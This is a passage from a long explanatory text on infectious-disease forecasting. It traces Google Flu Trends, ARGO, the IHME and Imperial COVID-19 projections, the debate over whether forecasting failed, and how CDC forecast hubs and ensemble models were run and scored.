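The revised estimates were lower but still usually too high. Lazer and colleagues found that they exceeded the CDC's figures in 23 of the first 31 weeks and overestimated the peak by about 30%. The revised estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for the model that used only CDC data and the time of year, and 0.085 for the combined model. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to show that any of these differences was real, but the combined model's advantage was clear when the team analyzed the ten regions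 together. Lazer and colleagues also warned that reducing the estimate whenever flu was in the news could hide a severe epidemic, which would also be in the news.

For 2014–15 Google launched its final Flu Trends model, which took in CDC figures as the season went on, as its critics had recommended. On 20 August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would stop maintaining its own website and give the search data to Columbia University's school of public health, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and the CDC. The only reason Google gave for closing the service was that it wanted to support specialists in infectious disease, but the service's reputation for overestimating flu may have been a factor.

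### A single data point

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Flu Trends with a much simpler model than its critics had used. This "recency heuristic" has no parameters to fit and estimates each week's ILI as the CDC's figure for the week before. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. The heuristic had the smaller error in most weeks in all ten regions.

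The comparison somewhat favours the heuristic, because it used corrected CDC figures that no one would have had at the time. When the team used the first published figures, for the weeks that had them, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The heuristic also depended on the CDC's report each Friday, while Google updated its estimate every day, so for most of the week an official would have had only the figure from two weeks before. But Google also did worse in the *Science* comparison, which used older data.

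Katsikopoulos and colleagues put the result down mainly to simplicity. Their heuristic ignored history, so it couldn't overfit it, and it responded quickly to the swine flu because it had no built-in assumption that flu comes in winter. Castle, in her *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agreed that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but doubted that simplicity made the heuristic accurate. The alternative in her title is adaptability. The heuristic updated every week, while Google left its model almost unchanged for four years. Testing a complex model that also updates every week can help to show whether simplicity or adaptability explains the accuracy.

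### Searches refitted every week

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built such a model. ARGO estimates the current week from the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks and the current volumes of 100 search queries:

$$y_t = \mu + (\alpha_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_{52}\, y_{t-52}) + (\beta_1 X_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_{100} X_{100,t}) + \varepsilon_t$$

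Here *y* is the share of visits for ILI, on the same log-odds scale that Google used, and *X* is the logarithm of a query's volume. Each week the researchers refit all the weights to the most recent 104 weeks, so a query that stops tracking flu soon loses its influence. Fitting 152 weights to 104 data points would normally cause severe overfitting. To prevent this, they add a penalty to the squared errors, proportional to the total size of the weights. A query gets a weight above zero only if it reduces the squared errors by more than it increases the penalty. On average, the model kept 14 of the 100 queries each week, and it often dropped ones like "basketball standings".

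They tested ARGO and several rival methods on past data, estimating each week using only data that would have been available then. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, divided by that of the recency heuristic. A number below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the heuristic.

| Season | Flu Trends | Last three CDC figures | Flu Trends + last three CDC figures | ARGO |
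|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

ARGO beat the heuristic in every season, which supports Castle's emphasis on adaptability. Google's last model also beat the heuristic nationally in 2014–15, the first season in which Google updated it with CDC figures as they came in.

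Adding Flu Trends to CDC data did not always help. In 2011–12 and 2012–13, the model that used both did worse than the one that used only CDC data, even though the researchers refitted it every week. Its weights probably still reflected earlier seasons, when Google's estimates were more accurate. Lazer's combined model avoided much of this problem by including Google's latest errors directly.

Correlation alone would not have revealed the failure of 2012–13. That season, the correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.926 for Flu Trends and 0.924 for the heuristic, although Google's error was more than four times as large. Week-to-week changes better show what searches could contribute. Over the whole period, changes in Google's estimate had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the CDC's figure, against 0.44 for the heuristic, which always reports a change one week late. Google's estimates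 were at the wrong level, but they often moved in the right direction earlier than the official data did.

ARGO had limits too. Its designers already knew how Flu Trends had failed, and they tested ARGO on the seasons in which Flu Trends had failed. Like Flu Trends, ARGO depends on search data that Google can change. When the designers downloaded the same queries from the public Google Trends site on 25 different days in April 2015, the figures differed, and so did ARGO's estimates. ARGO also got the timing of the 2012–13 peak wrong by a week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends.

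Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, got a similar result with a simpler model that kept updating the relationship between Google's estimates, past flu levels and current ones. Including Flu Trends cut the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data they fitted the model to.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that critics had judged the service too harshly. Google had always presented it as a supplement to official surveillance, and most studies had compared its estimates with final CDC figures that were not available at the time. Kandula and Shaman used an archive of the figures the CDC first released, and trained a model to correct Google's estimate using the previous three weeks of CDC and Google data. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, under which doubling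 a miss quadruples its weight.

| | CDC data only, forecast one week ahead | Flu Trends, uncorrected | Flu Trends, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seasons from 2010 to 2015, without 2012–13 | 0.301 | 0.382 | 0.215 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |

In ordinary seasons, the correction cut Google's error by 44% and made it more accurate than a forecast from CDC data alone. In 2012–13 it removed 89% of the error, which supports Kandula and Shaman's claim that Google could have avoided its most extreme failures, but a forecast from CDC data alone would still have been more accurate that winter. They also write that the corrected estimates beat the CDC's own first release. Their tables don't support this, since the first release had an error of only 0.143 over nearly the same seasons, though the CDC published it six days after the week had ended.

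The corrected estimates also improved forecasts by providing an extra week of information. Adding them to a standard forecasting model reduced its mean squared error for one to four weeks ahead from 0.761 to 0.605. The error fell in every season and in all but two of the ten regions.

These tests all used past seasons. Kandula and Shaman report that their own search-based nowcasts had no large errors in 2017–18 and 2018–19, two winters with unusually large and long flu outbreaks.

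## COVID-19 death projections in spring 2020

Google's engineers had data from several flu seasons when they built Flu Trends. In March 2020, forecasters of COVID-19 deaths had a few weeks of data, and Wuhan was the only city where a large epidemic had risen and subsided. Most forecasters used mechanistic models, which simulate how infection passes from person to person, but the first model to become widely used in the United States was not mechanistic.

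The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, released its death projections on 26 March. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* recounts that mechanistic models mostly implied that nearly everyone would catch the virus unless governments acted, and that these models struggled to allow for changes in people's behaviour. IHME's team instead fitted a curve to death counts. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, they thought deaths were reported more accurately than cases while tests were scarce.

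### A bell curve fitted to deaths

Let *D*(*t*) be the deaths so far per head of population, *t* days after a place passes 0.31 deaths per million. IHME assumed that

$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\Big[1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(\alpha(t-\beta)\big)\Big]$$

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The final death toll per head is *p*, the day on which daily deaths peak is β, and α sets how steeply they rise. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

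$$D'(t) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-\alpha^2(t-\beta)^2}$$

This is a symmetrical bell curve, so deaths fall as fast as they rose and half of them come after the peak. The equation has no terms for infections, immunity or contact between people, and it cannot produce a second wave.

Only 27 states had enough deaths to fit a curve. To estimate where those curves would peak, the team relied on places where the epidemic was further along, above all Wuhan. They counted the days in each place between reaching 0.31 deaths per million and imposing strict social distancing. A day when one or two measures were in force counted as part of a day. They used Wuhan's record to estimate how much a delay should raise or postpone the peak. They assumed that any state that had not yet closed schools and businesses, told people to stay at home and restricted travel would do so within a week and keep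 the measures in place.

They then worked back from deaths to hospital beds. For states with fewer than five deaths, such as Hawaii, they used the ratio of hospital admissions to deaths from the seven US locations with the most cases. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* describes how Hawaii officials consulted the model while deciding whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into wards.

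IHME first projected 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106, and fewer than ten deaths a day by early June. Deborah Birx, the White House's pandemic response coordinator, cited the model at a press briefing on 29 March (Schroeder, *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, 2021). In early April, IHME cut its projected total to about 60,000. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* reports that the country passed that figure before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) counts about 516 deaths a day in the week ending 4 July.

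The March interval was wide enough to include the death toll on 1 July. The April revision used more data, but its central estimate was further from that toll.

### Two ceilings

The peak of an epidemic is very hard to predict from the early part of its curve. *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020), a critique of the IHME model, pointed out that several curves can fit the same early data but imply very different death tolls.

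A logistic curve, the standard S-shaped growth curve, shows why. Suppose that cases grow at 20% a day at first, and that growth slows as the total *C* nears a ceiling *K*:

$$\text{daily growth} = 20\% \times \left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right)$$

Compare an epidemic with a ceiling of 10,000 cases and one with a ceiling of 100,000.

| Cases so far | Growth, ceiling 10,000 | Growth, ceiling 100,000 | New cases a day |
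|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19.0% | 19.9% | 95 and 100 |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 19.8% | 180 and 198 |
| 2,000 | 16.0% | 19.6% | 320 and 392 |
| 5,000 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 500 and 950 |

At 500 total cases, the two epidemics differ by about five new cases a day. A daily count near 100 varies by about 10 by chance, and late or missing reports add more variation. The smaller epidemic will peak about 15 days later, at 500 new cases a day, and the larger about 26 days later, at 5,000. By the time the counts differ clearly, at perhaps 2,000 total cases, the smaller epidemic is only a week from its peak.

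A real forecaster has a harder task because she also has to estimate the starting growth rate. An epidemic that starts out growing at 19.1% a day, with a ceiling of 100,000 cases, is growing at 19.0% when it reaches 500 cases, the same rate as the one with a ceiling of 10,000.

Reporting delays make the fitted peak too early. On a bell curve, the growth rate of daily deaths falls by the same amount every day, so a fit extends any slowdown in a straight line until growth reaches zero at the peak. If growth was 20% a day last week and is 15% this week, the fitted peak is three weeks away. If missing reports make this week's growth look like 10%, the fitted peak is one week away.

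IHME's model needed a complete death curve to copy, and Wuhan had one. Jewell and colleagues noted that few other places did, and that those which had flattened their curves earliest were poor guides to the rest. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely. IHME in effect assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere. Its projection of deaths in New York rose from 10,243 on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March. Jewell and colleagues concluded that the model might be reliable only for short-term projections.

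### Next-day deaths and the 95% intervals

The shortest-term projections also did badly. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared each state's reported deaths with the 95% interval that IHME had published the day before. The reported deaths should have fallen inside the interval in about 95% of states.

| Deaths reported on | Inside the interval | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
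| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

In the first four days, death counts in 51% to 76% of states fell outside the published intervals. Intervals published closer to the date were no more accurate. For 1 April, death counts in 43% of states fell inside the intervals published three days ahead, compared with 37% for those published two days ahead and 24% for those published the day before.

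Coverage improved in April mainly because IHME made its intervals much wider, while its central estimates got no better. In early May, a major revision narrowed the intervals and coverage fell sharply again. IHME had begun to smooth the death counts before fitting its model to them. It replaced each day's running total with a three-day average and repeated this ten times, which could spread a day's deaths over ten days on either side. The new intervals described the smoothed trend, which varies far less than the daily counts.

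Some of these misses probably reflect weekend reporting, since 2 May 2020 was a Saturday and many health departments report fewer deaths at weekends. The share of states below their interval rose to 59% on Sunday and 71% on Monday, and on Tuesday the misses were split about evenly between above and below. The first test day, when nearly half the states came in below, was also a Monday. IHME's projections may therefore have been closer to the true trend than the table suggests, but a 95% interval for daily deaths should still account for weekend reporting.

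Other models were not clearly better. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined four models of daily deaths in New York State between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the death counts used to train the models, and no model was clearly the best. The paper recommends that forecasters choose their tests in advance, as researchers do in a clinical trial.

### What IHME was projecting, and what it changed

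Schroeder, a philosopher, argues that critics misread the IHME model. The projections on IHME's website were headed "assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the country never had restrictions of that kind. The 60,000 deaths would then be a scenario projection, as defined earlier, and the 107,000 deaths by the end of May do not refute it. The figure was not absurd as a best case, since Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave. On this reading, the White House misused the model by citing it to support a short extension of much weaker measures.

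IHME, however, described its work as forecasting. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), its April paper, says that hospital planners need forecasts of the "most likely trajectory". IHME's director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." Schroeder acknowledges these statements but gives more weight to the stated assumption.

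His argument can explain the error in the 60,000 projection but not the errors in the next-day predictions. Most people who died on 31 March had caught the virus weeks earlier, and nothing states did in April or May could have changed that day's count.

IHME dropped pure curve-fitting after 29 April. It first combined its death estimates with a mechanistic model of transmission, and in late May it replaced the bell curves with splines, flexible curves made of short joined pieces. *The Use of System Dynamics Methodology in Building a COVID-19 Confirmed Case* says the combined version accounted for distancing rules, people's movements, testing and contact tracing, so it could show a resurgence if states relaxed their rules. IHME also began to publish separate projections for different policies, including near-universal mask use and a steady easing of restrictions, which made it harder to mistake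 a projection based on one assumed policy for a prediction of what governments would do. By October, Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020) had titled the institute's work *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*.

### Report 9

Ten days before IHME released its model, a team at Imperial College London published the best-known mechanistic projection, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). *Report 9* simulated the populations of Great Britain and the United States person by person, using census and survey data to place people in households, schools and workplaces. Infection passed between people who met in those places or in the wider community. The team assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others at the start (the number called R₀) and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

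One projection was that if nobody did anything about the virus, 81% of people in Britain and the United States would catch it. About 510,000 people would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and the need for critical care beds would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

The arithmetic behind these totals is simple. In the most basic transmission model, the share of people *z* who eventually catch a disease satisfies

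$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

With R₀ at 2.4, this gives 88%. The simulation's 81% is somewhat lower, probably because its people did not mix at random. If 81% of about 65 million people were infected and 0.9% of those infected died, there would be roughly 470,000 deaths, close to the simulation's figure for Britain.

The team also ran the simulation with various measures in force.

| Measures in Great Britain (R₀ = 2.4) | Projected deaths |
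|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing by over-70s, for about three months | about 250,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing by everyone, switched on and off over two years | 85,000–98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities also closing | 8,700–39,000 |

The first row cannot be scored as a forecast, because it assumed no controls or spontaneous changes in behaviour, and that condition never held. *Report 9* called this scenario "unlikely", and the report's purpose was to help governments choose among the rows. Both countries soon brought in restrictions. A low death toll afterwards is compatible with the projection being either right or far too high.

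Many readers still took it as a prediction. The text says "we would predict" 510,000 deaths, and *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* notes that Ferguson repeated figures on this scale to the press, which reported them the next day.

Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports that restrictions had averted 470,000 deaths in the UK by 4 May, and that only 3.2–4.0% of people in 11 European countries had caught the virus. Imperial researchers also worked on the model that produced these figures, so the figures are not an independent test of the earlier projections. A separate model from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) projected 250,000–470,000 deaths in an unmitigated UK epidemic, so the result did not depend on one team's code. But both teams had only the same few weeks of worldwide experience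 with the virus to draw on.

Epidemiologists can check the assumptions by estimating R₀ from how fast cases grew before people changed their behaviour, and the fatality rate by dividing deaths by the number of people infected, which they estimate by testing blood samples for antibodies. The fatality rate matters a great deal because projected deaths rise in proportion to it. Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4%, which by itself would move the British total from about 230,000 to about 790,000. They took the rate from a paper by members of the same team, which used data on deaths in China and on passengers from six flights and a cruise ship.

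The assumption about critical care was not far off for New York on 10 April, though one state on one day is thin evidence. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care, for ten days each, and that the average hospital stay would be 10.4 days. Critical care patients would then make up about 3 ÷ 10.4, or 29%, of those in hospital at any moment. New York reported 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital that day, with 4,908, or 26%, in intensive care.

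### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued in June 2020 that COVID-19 forecasting had failed, and later expanded the argument into a journal article. Ioannidis is an epidemiologist known for criticizing weak medical research. Cripps and Tanner are statisticians who had also worked on a study of IHME's next-day prediction intervals.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
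| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April, as numbers in intensive care began to fall |
| Tennessee would need 15,500 beds at its peak | Within days, the same model projected 1,232 |
| Over 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening | 896 deaths |
| 3,100–65,000 UK deaths from swine flu in 2009 | 457 deaths |

Ioannidis and colleagues blame the forecasting errors on poor data, secret methods, groupthink, and models that assume everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. They also think extreme forecasts are more likely to get published. In their view, the errors led hospitals to empty their wards for patients who never came, people with heart attacks to stay home, and governments to keep costly restrictions for too long.

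The examples show that some influential projections were badly wrong, but not how often projections were wrong. They were chosen to illustrate the paper's point, and the hospital examples came from news coverage of influential forecasts. Several of the projections describe what might happen without restrictions, or give an upper figure, as in "up to 140,000". The statistician Andrew Gelman made a related point in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a reply on his blog. The political columnist John Fund had attacked Ferguson's record by comparing the upper bounds of his past forecasts with actual deaths, but upper bounds are supposed to be too high most of the time. The swine flu example is sounder, because the outcome fell below even the bottom of the range. The examples are also all overestimates, whereas IHME's April total, which had the White House's attention, was much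 too low.

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, criticized both the forecasters and their critics. He argued that a single-number forecast is useless for something as variable as a pandemic's death toll, whose average depends heavily on rare disasters, and that policy should guard against those disasters. On this view, uncertainty about a growing epidemic is a reason to act early.

This argument is strong largely because growth compounds. If 100 cases grow by 15% a day, there are about 6,600 after 30 days. If growth is instead equally likely to be 10% or 20% a day, there are about 1,700 or 23,700 cases, an average of 12,700. Uncertainty about the growth rate nearly doubles the expected number of cases, even though the average rate is still 15%.

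Ioannidis and colleagues reply that Taleb's comparisons with seat belts and fire insurance assume that precaution does little harm. They write that a long lockdown could be like paying more for the insurance than the house is worth. They also object that Taleb drew his evidence on extreme death tolls from 72 famous epidemics and left out countless small, unrecorded outbreaks. They agree that an immediate lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths seemed possible, but they dispute how long to keep restrictions as better data come in. The answer depends on the harms of lockdown as much as on forecasts of deaths. Taleb's argument is strong for March 2020 but weakens with each month of evidence.

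Ioannidis, one of the critics, was also wrong. On 9 April, he estimated that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season, but the toll passed 60,000 before the end of the month. Gelman complained that the June article listed other people's failures without mentioning this one. The journal version acknowledges that forecasts by one of its authors failed.

Critics also often quote a figure of 10,000 US deaths from an article Ioannidis wrote in March, but this is a weaker criticism. It was his calculation of the deaths if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, and the journal article describes it as one of two extreme scenarios, the other being 40 million deaths. The defence of *Report 9*, that its condition never held, applies equally to this number. The 1% assumption is still open to criticism, because nothing known in March suggested that an unchecked epidemic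 would stop there.

The June article also reproduced a 3 June snapshot of eight models' forecasts from a public site that collected them. For US deaths in the week ending 4 July, the central estimates ranged from 2,419 to 11,190, and the 95% intervals together spanned under 100 to over 16,000. Ioannidis and colleagues presented the snapshot as evidence of confusion. The actual total was about 3,600 (516 a day), between the lowest and highest estimates but much nearer the lowest. The site's organisers later scored such forecasts systematically.

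## Forecast hubs and ensembles, 2013 to 2026

Ioannidis and colleagues took their snapshot from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public site whose design came from flu forecasting. In the early 2010s researchers had plenty of flu models, but most published their results months or years after the season, using different targets and measures of accuracy. Rebecca Borchering of the CDC described this situation at a workshop reported in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. As a result, health officials could not tell which models would have helped them at the time.

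### The CDC's flu contests

In November 2013 the CDC announced a contest to predict the coming flu season, with a $75,000 prize. *Results from the … Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules. Every two weeks, teams had to use some form of digital data to forecast when the season would start, when it would peak, how high the peak would be and how long the season would last. Of the nine teams that met all the requirements, six used Twitter and five used Google Flu Trends, which had been less accurate the previous winter than in any earlier one. Three judges marked the entries out of 100, with 65 points for accuracy.

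The season peaked in the last week of December, and most of the forecasters recognised the peak after it had passed. On 2 December, one of the 13 forecasts put the peak within a week of the right date. Two did on 2 January, when the CDC's data still ended just before the peak, and 11 did by 30 January. The judges gave the prize to Jeffrey Shaman's team at Columbia University. Shaman later argued that critics had treated Flu Trends too harshly.

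The CDC has run the contest, now called FluSight, every season since, except in 2020–21, when there was very little flu. According to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, by that season teams submitted probabilities every week, and the CDC scored them with a version of the logarithmic score instead of relying on judges.

Each rule removes one way for a team to appear more accurate than it is. The CDC fixes the targets in advance, so a team cannot choose afterwards to report only what it got right. Weekly deadlines prevent teams from using figures that arrive later. A public archive preserves the bad forecasts along with the good ones, and a single score stops each team from picking the measure that makes it look best.

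### Seven seasons, 22 models

One season is weak evidence of how good a model is, just as one winter of testing was for Flu Trends. Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, compared 22 models from five institutions over the seven seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. The group formed only in 2017, so at least some of the forecasts were reconstructions of what a model would have produced at the time. They used an archive of the CDC's unrevised figures to avoid giving the models information from the future.

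Each model's score was the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Higher was better, and the score fell sharply if a model gave almost no chance to something that then happened. The baseline, a forecast built only from past seasons, scored 0.20, and 16 of the 22 models did better. The best scored 0.37. It was a weighted combination of other models, built by the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University. Even so, ten models beat it in at least one season.

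The models' advantage over the baseline shrank quickly as they forecast further ahead. Fifteen of the 22 models beat the baseline in at least six of the seven seasons at one week beyond the latest data, but only seven did at four weeks. The CDC's figures were about two weeks old when the teams used them, so the one-week and two-week forecasts were nowcasts. The models again predicted peaks poorly. Before the peak, only one model gave, on average, more than a 30% chance to a peak height close to the true one.

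Reich and colleagues also tested two common beliefs about what makes a good model. One is that a model that represents infection and immunity should do better than a purely statistical one. The three best models of each kind scored almost the same on most targets, and the statistical ones were slightly better for forecasts one week ahead. A likely reason is that reported ILI depends on when people go to the doctor and how clinics report it, which transmission models leave out.

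The other belief, that late and revised data seriously harm forecasts, held up well. When the first report was too low by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, forecasts made from it scored 0.29 lower, a large loss given that the best model averaged 0.37. Revisions could even change dates that seemed settled. In early 2016, data for the region that includes New York showed the flu season starting in the second week of the year. A revision in about week 12 moved the start to December, and another in week 21 moved it to late January.

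Seven seasons is still a small sample, since the regions tend to have bad years together. Fourteen months before the COVID-19 pandemic, Reich and colleagues warned against using their results to predict how the same models would perform in a pandemic.

### How the COVID-19 hub worked

The CDC and Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April 2020, about ten days after IHME released its first projections. The hub processed each forecast in five steps.

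1. Each week a team uploaded a file in a standard format. Every line gave a place, a target (such as deaths in California next week), a probability level and a number. There were 23 levels, running from 1% to 99%. If the number at the 97.5% level was 400, the team thought there was a 97.5% chance of 400 deaths or fewer. The numbers at 2.5% and 97.5% together make a 95% interval, so the 23 levels contain a median and 11 intervals, which is what the weighted interval score needs.
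2. The hub checked the file. Only forecasts with all 23 levels for each of the next four weeks could enter the combined forecast, and a team with several versions of a model had to name in advance the one it wanted scored.
3. The hub made its own baseline from last week's number of deaths, with intervals based on past week-to-week changes.
4. It combined the eligible forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public communications.
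5. Once the deaths were in, it scored everything against the counts kept by Johns Hopkins University.

About 6% of the submissions that the organisers scored arrived or changed more than a day after the deadline. These teams had to attest that they were fixing errors in their code and had used no newer data.

The hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but most teams made assumptions about how governments and the public would behave. A sister project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, collected scenario projections.

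### Why combining helps, and when it does not

Suppose three models predict 80, 100 and 150 deaths, and 110 people die. The models miss by 30, 10 and 40, an average of about 27, while their median, 100, misses by 10. The high and low errors partly cancel, and forecasters don't need to know in advance which model to trust.

Now suppose the models predict 80, 90 and 95, and 150 people die. The median, 90, misses by 60, about as much as the models' average miss of 62. All three forecasts were too low, so any average of them is also too low.

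For the mean there is an exact rule. If *f̄* is the mean of *n* forecasts *f₁* to *fₙ*, and *y* is the outcome, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the models minus the spread of the models around their mean.

| Forecasts | Outcome | Models' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
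|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 150 | 110 | 867 | 867 | 0 |
| 80, 90, 95 | 150 | 3,842 | 39 | 3,803 |

The mean can therefore never do worse than the average model by this measure, and its advantage is only as large as the disagreement among the models. A hub full of near-copies of one model would gain almost nothing from averaging them. Agreement among the models also does not show that they are right, since they may share an assumption that is about to fail.

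In the first example the mean is 110, which is exactly right and beats the median. The COVID-19 hub started with a mean, averaging all the models at each probability level. But if the third team mistakenly submits 1,500 instead of 150, the mean jumps to 560, while the median stays at 100. With dozens of teams changing their code every week, at least one forecast was likely to be far off. From the week ending 25 July 2020 the hub used the median. However, the median has no guarantee like the one above. If two models predict 90 and 100, a third predicts 150 and the outcome is 150, the median misses by 50, while the models miss by an average of only 37. When only one model correctly predicts a change, the median doesn't reflect it.

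### Seventy-nine weeks of death forecasts

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) is the main test of the hub and covers weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. More than 90 research groups submitted forecasts. Twenty-seven individual models, including the baseline, qualified by having complete forecasts for at least 25 places in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. Of the 26 models built by outside teams, 17 beat the baseline, one tied with it and eight did worse.

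The table shows a selection of models. The first column of figures gives each model's WIS relative to the baseline's, adjusted for the difficulty of the weeks and places the model covered.

| Model | Relative WIS | Deaths inside 95% intervals | Deaths inside 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
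| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

The mechanistic model that replaced IHME's bell curve was fairly good by then, with errors 21% smaller than the baseline's. But its 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes, so it was still overconfident, as the bell curve had been in spring 2020.

The ensemble narrowly came first, and its advantage was dependability. It ranked in the top half of the models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory. It also made the single best forecast less often than any other model, as one would expect of a forecast that is always in the middle of the others. An official in June 2020 could not have known that UMass-MechBayes would do almost as well over the next 16 months, but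 could have used the ensemble without having to predict which model would do well. Judging by its name, the worst model in the table was also an ensemble. Its intervals contained about as many outcomes as the baseline's, so a few very large misses probably ruined its average.

Extra data did not reliably help. Nine of the models used records of people's movements, and ten used demographic data. Four of the seven best individual models used something beyond counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths. This is weak evidence either way, as Cramer and colleagues point out, because the models differed in many other respects and teams kept changing them. A hub can show which forecasts were good, but finding out whether a data source helped requires running the same model with and without it.

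Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams made forecasts 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated the chance that deaths would rise.

However, more models beat the baseline at longer range, 11 at one week and 19 at four weeks, which is the reverse of the flu result. Much of the difference comes from the baselines. A forecast of "the same as last week" is hard to beat one week ahead but gets steadily worse after that, whereas the average of past flu seasons is equally vague at any range. A claim that a model beats "the baseline" therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used and how far ahead the forecast was.

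The ensemble did worst when deaths were changing fast. Most models predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and the ensemble made the same errors. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside its 95% prediction intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan at least 95% did, but only because the intervals were very wide. The four-week forecasts from early December 2020 were the ensemble's worst, and 15 of the 26 other models beat it that week.

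Scoring models only on turning points would put a model that predicts a peak every week in first place, because it would be right whenever a peak came. Deaths are also among the easier things to forecast in an epidemic, because they follow infections by several weeks, and the hub's forecasts of cases did much worse.

### Europe, and a hub for the present

A European hub repeated the exercise for 32 countries from March 2021. Sherratt and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found that the ensemble scored better than 91% of the participating models' forecasts of deaths and 83% of their forecasts of cases. Combining the models with a median instead of a mean mattered more than any scheme they tried for giving better models more weight.

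Germany had the different problem of working out how many people had already gone into hospital. The government tied its restrictions to the number of hospitalisations over seven days, but it dated each hospitalisation by the day the person's infection was reported, not the day of admission. Someone who tested positive on 1 December and entered hospital on the 15th counted towards 1 December, so the figure for any day kept growing for weeks or even months.

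*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram et al., 2023) describes a hub in which independent teams used eight methods to estimate the final figures every day from November 2021 to April 2022. The teams had registered the evaluation plan in advance. The methods removed most of the bias, but most teams underestimated how many reports would arrive very late, so their nowcasts were slightly too low and nearly all their intervals were too narrow. A mean of all the nowcasts did best for the most recent days, but over the whole period the best was a single model that allowed for longer delays than the others did. It could beat the average because most teams had made the same mistake, as in the second example above.

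### Flu again, with a new target

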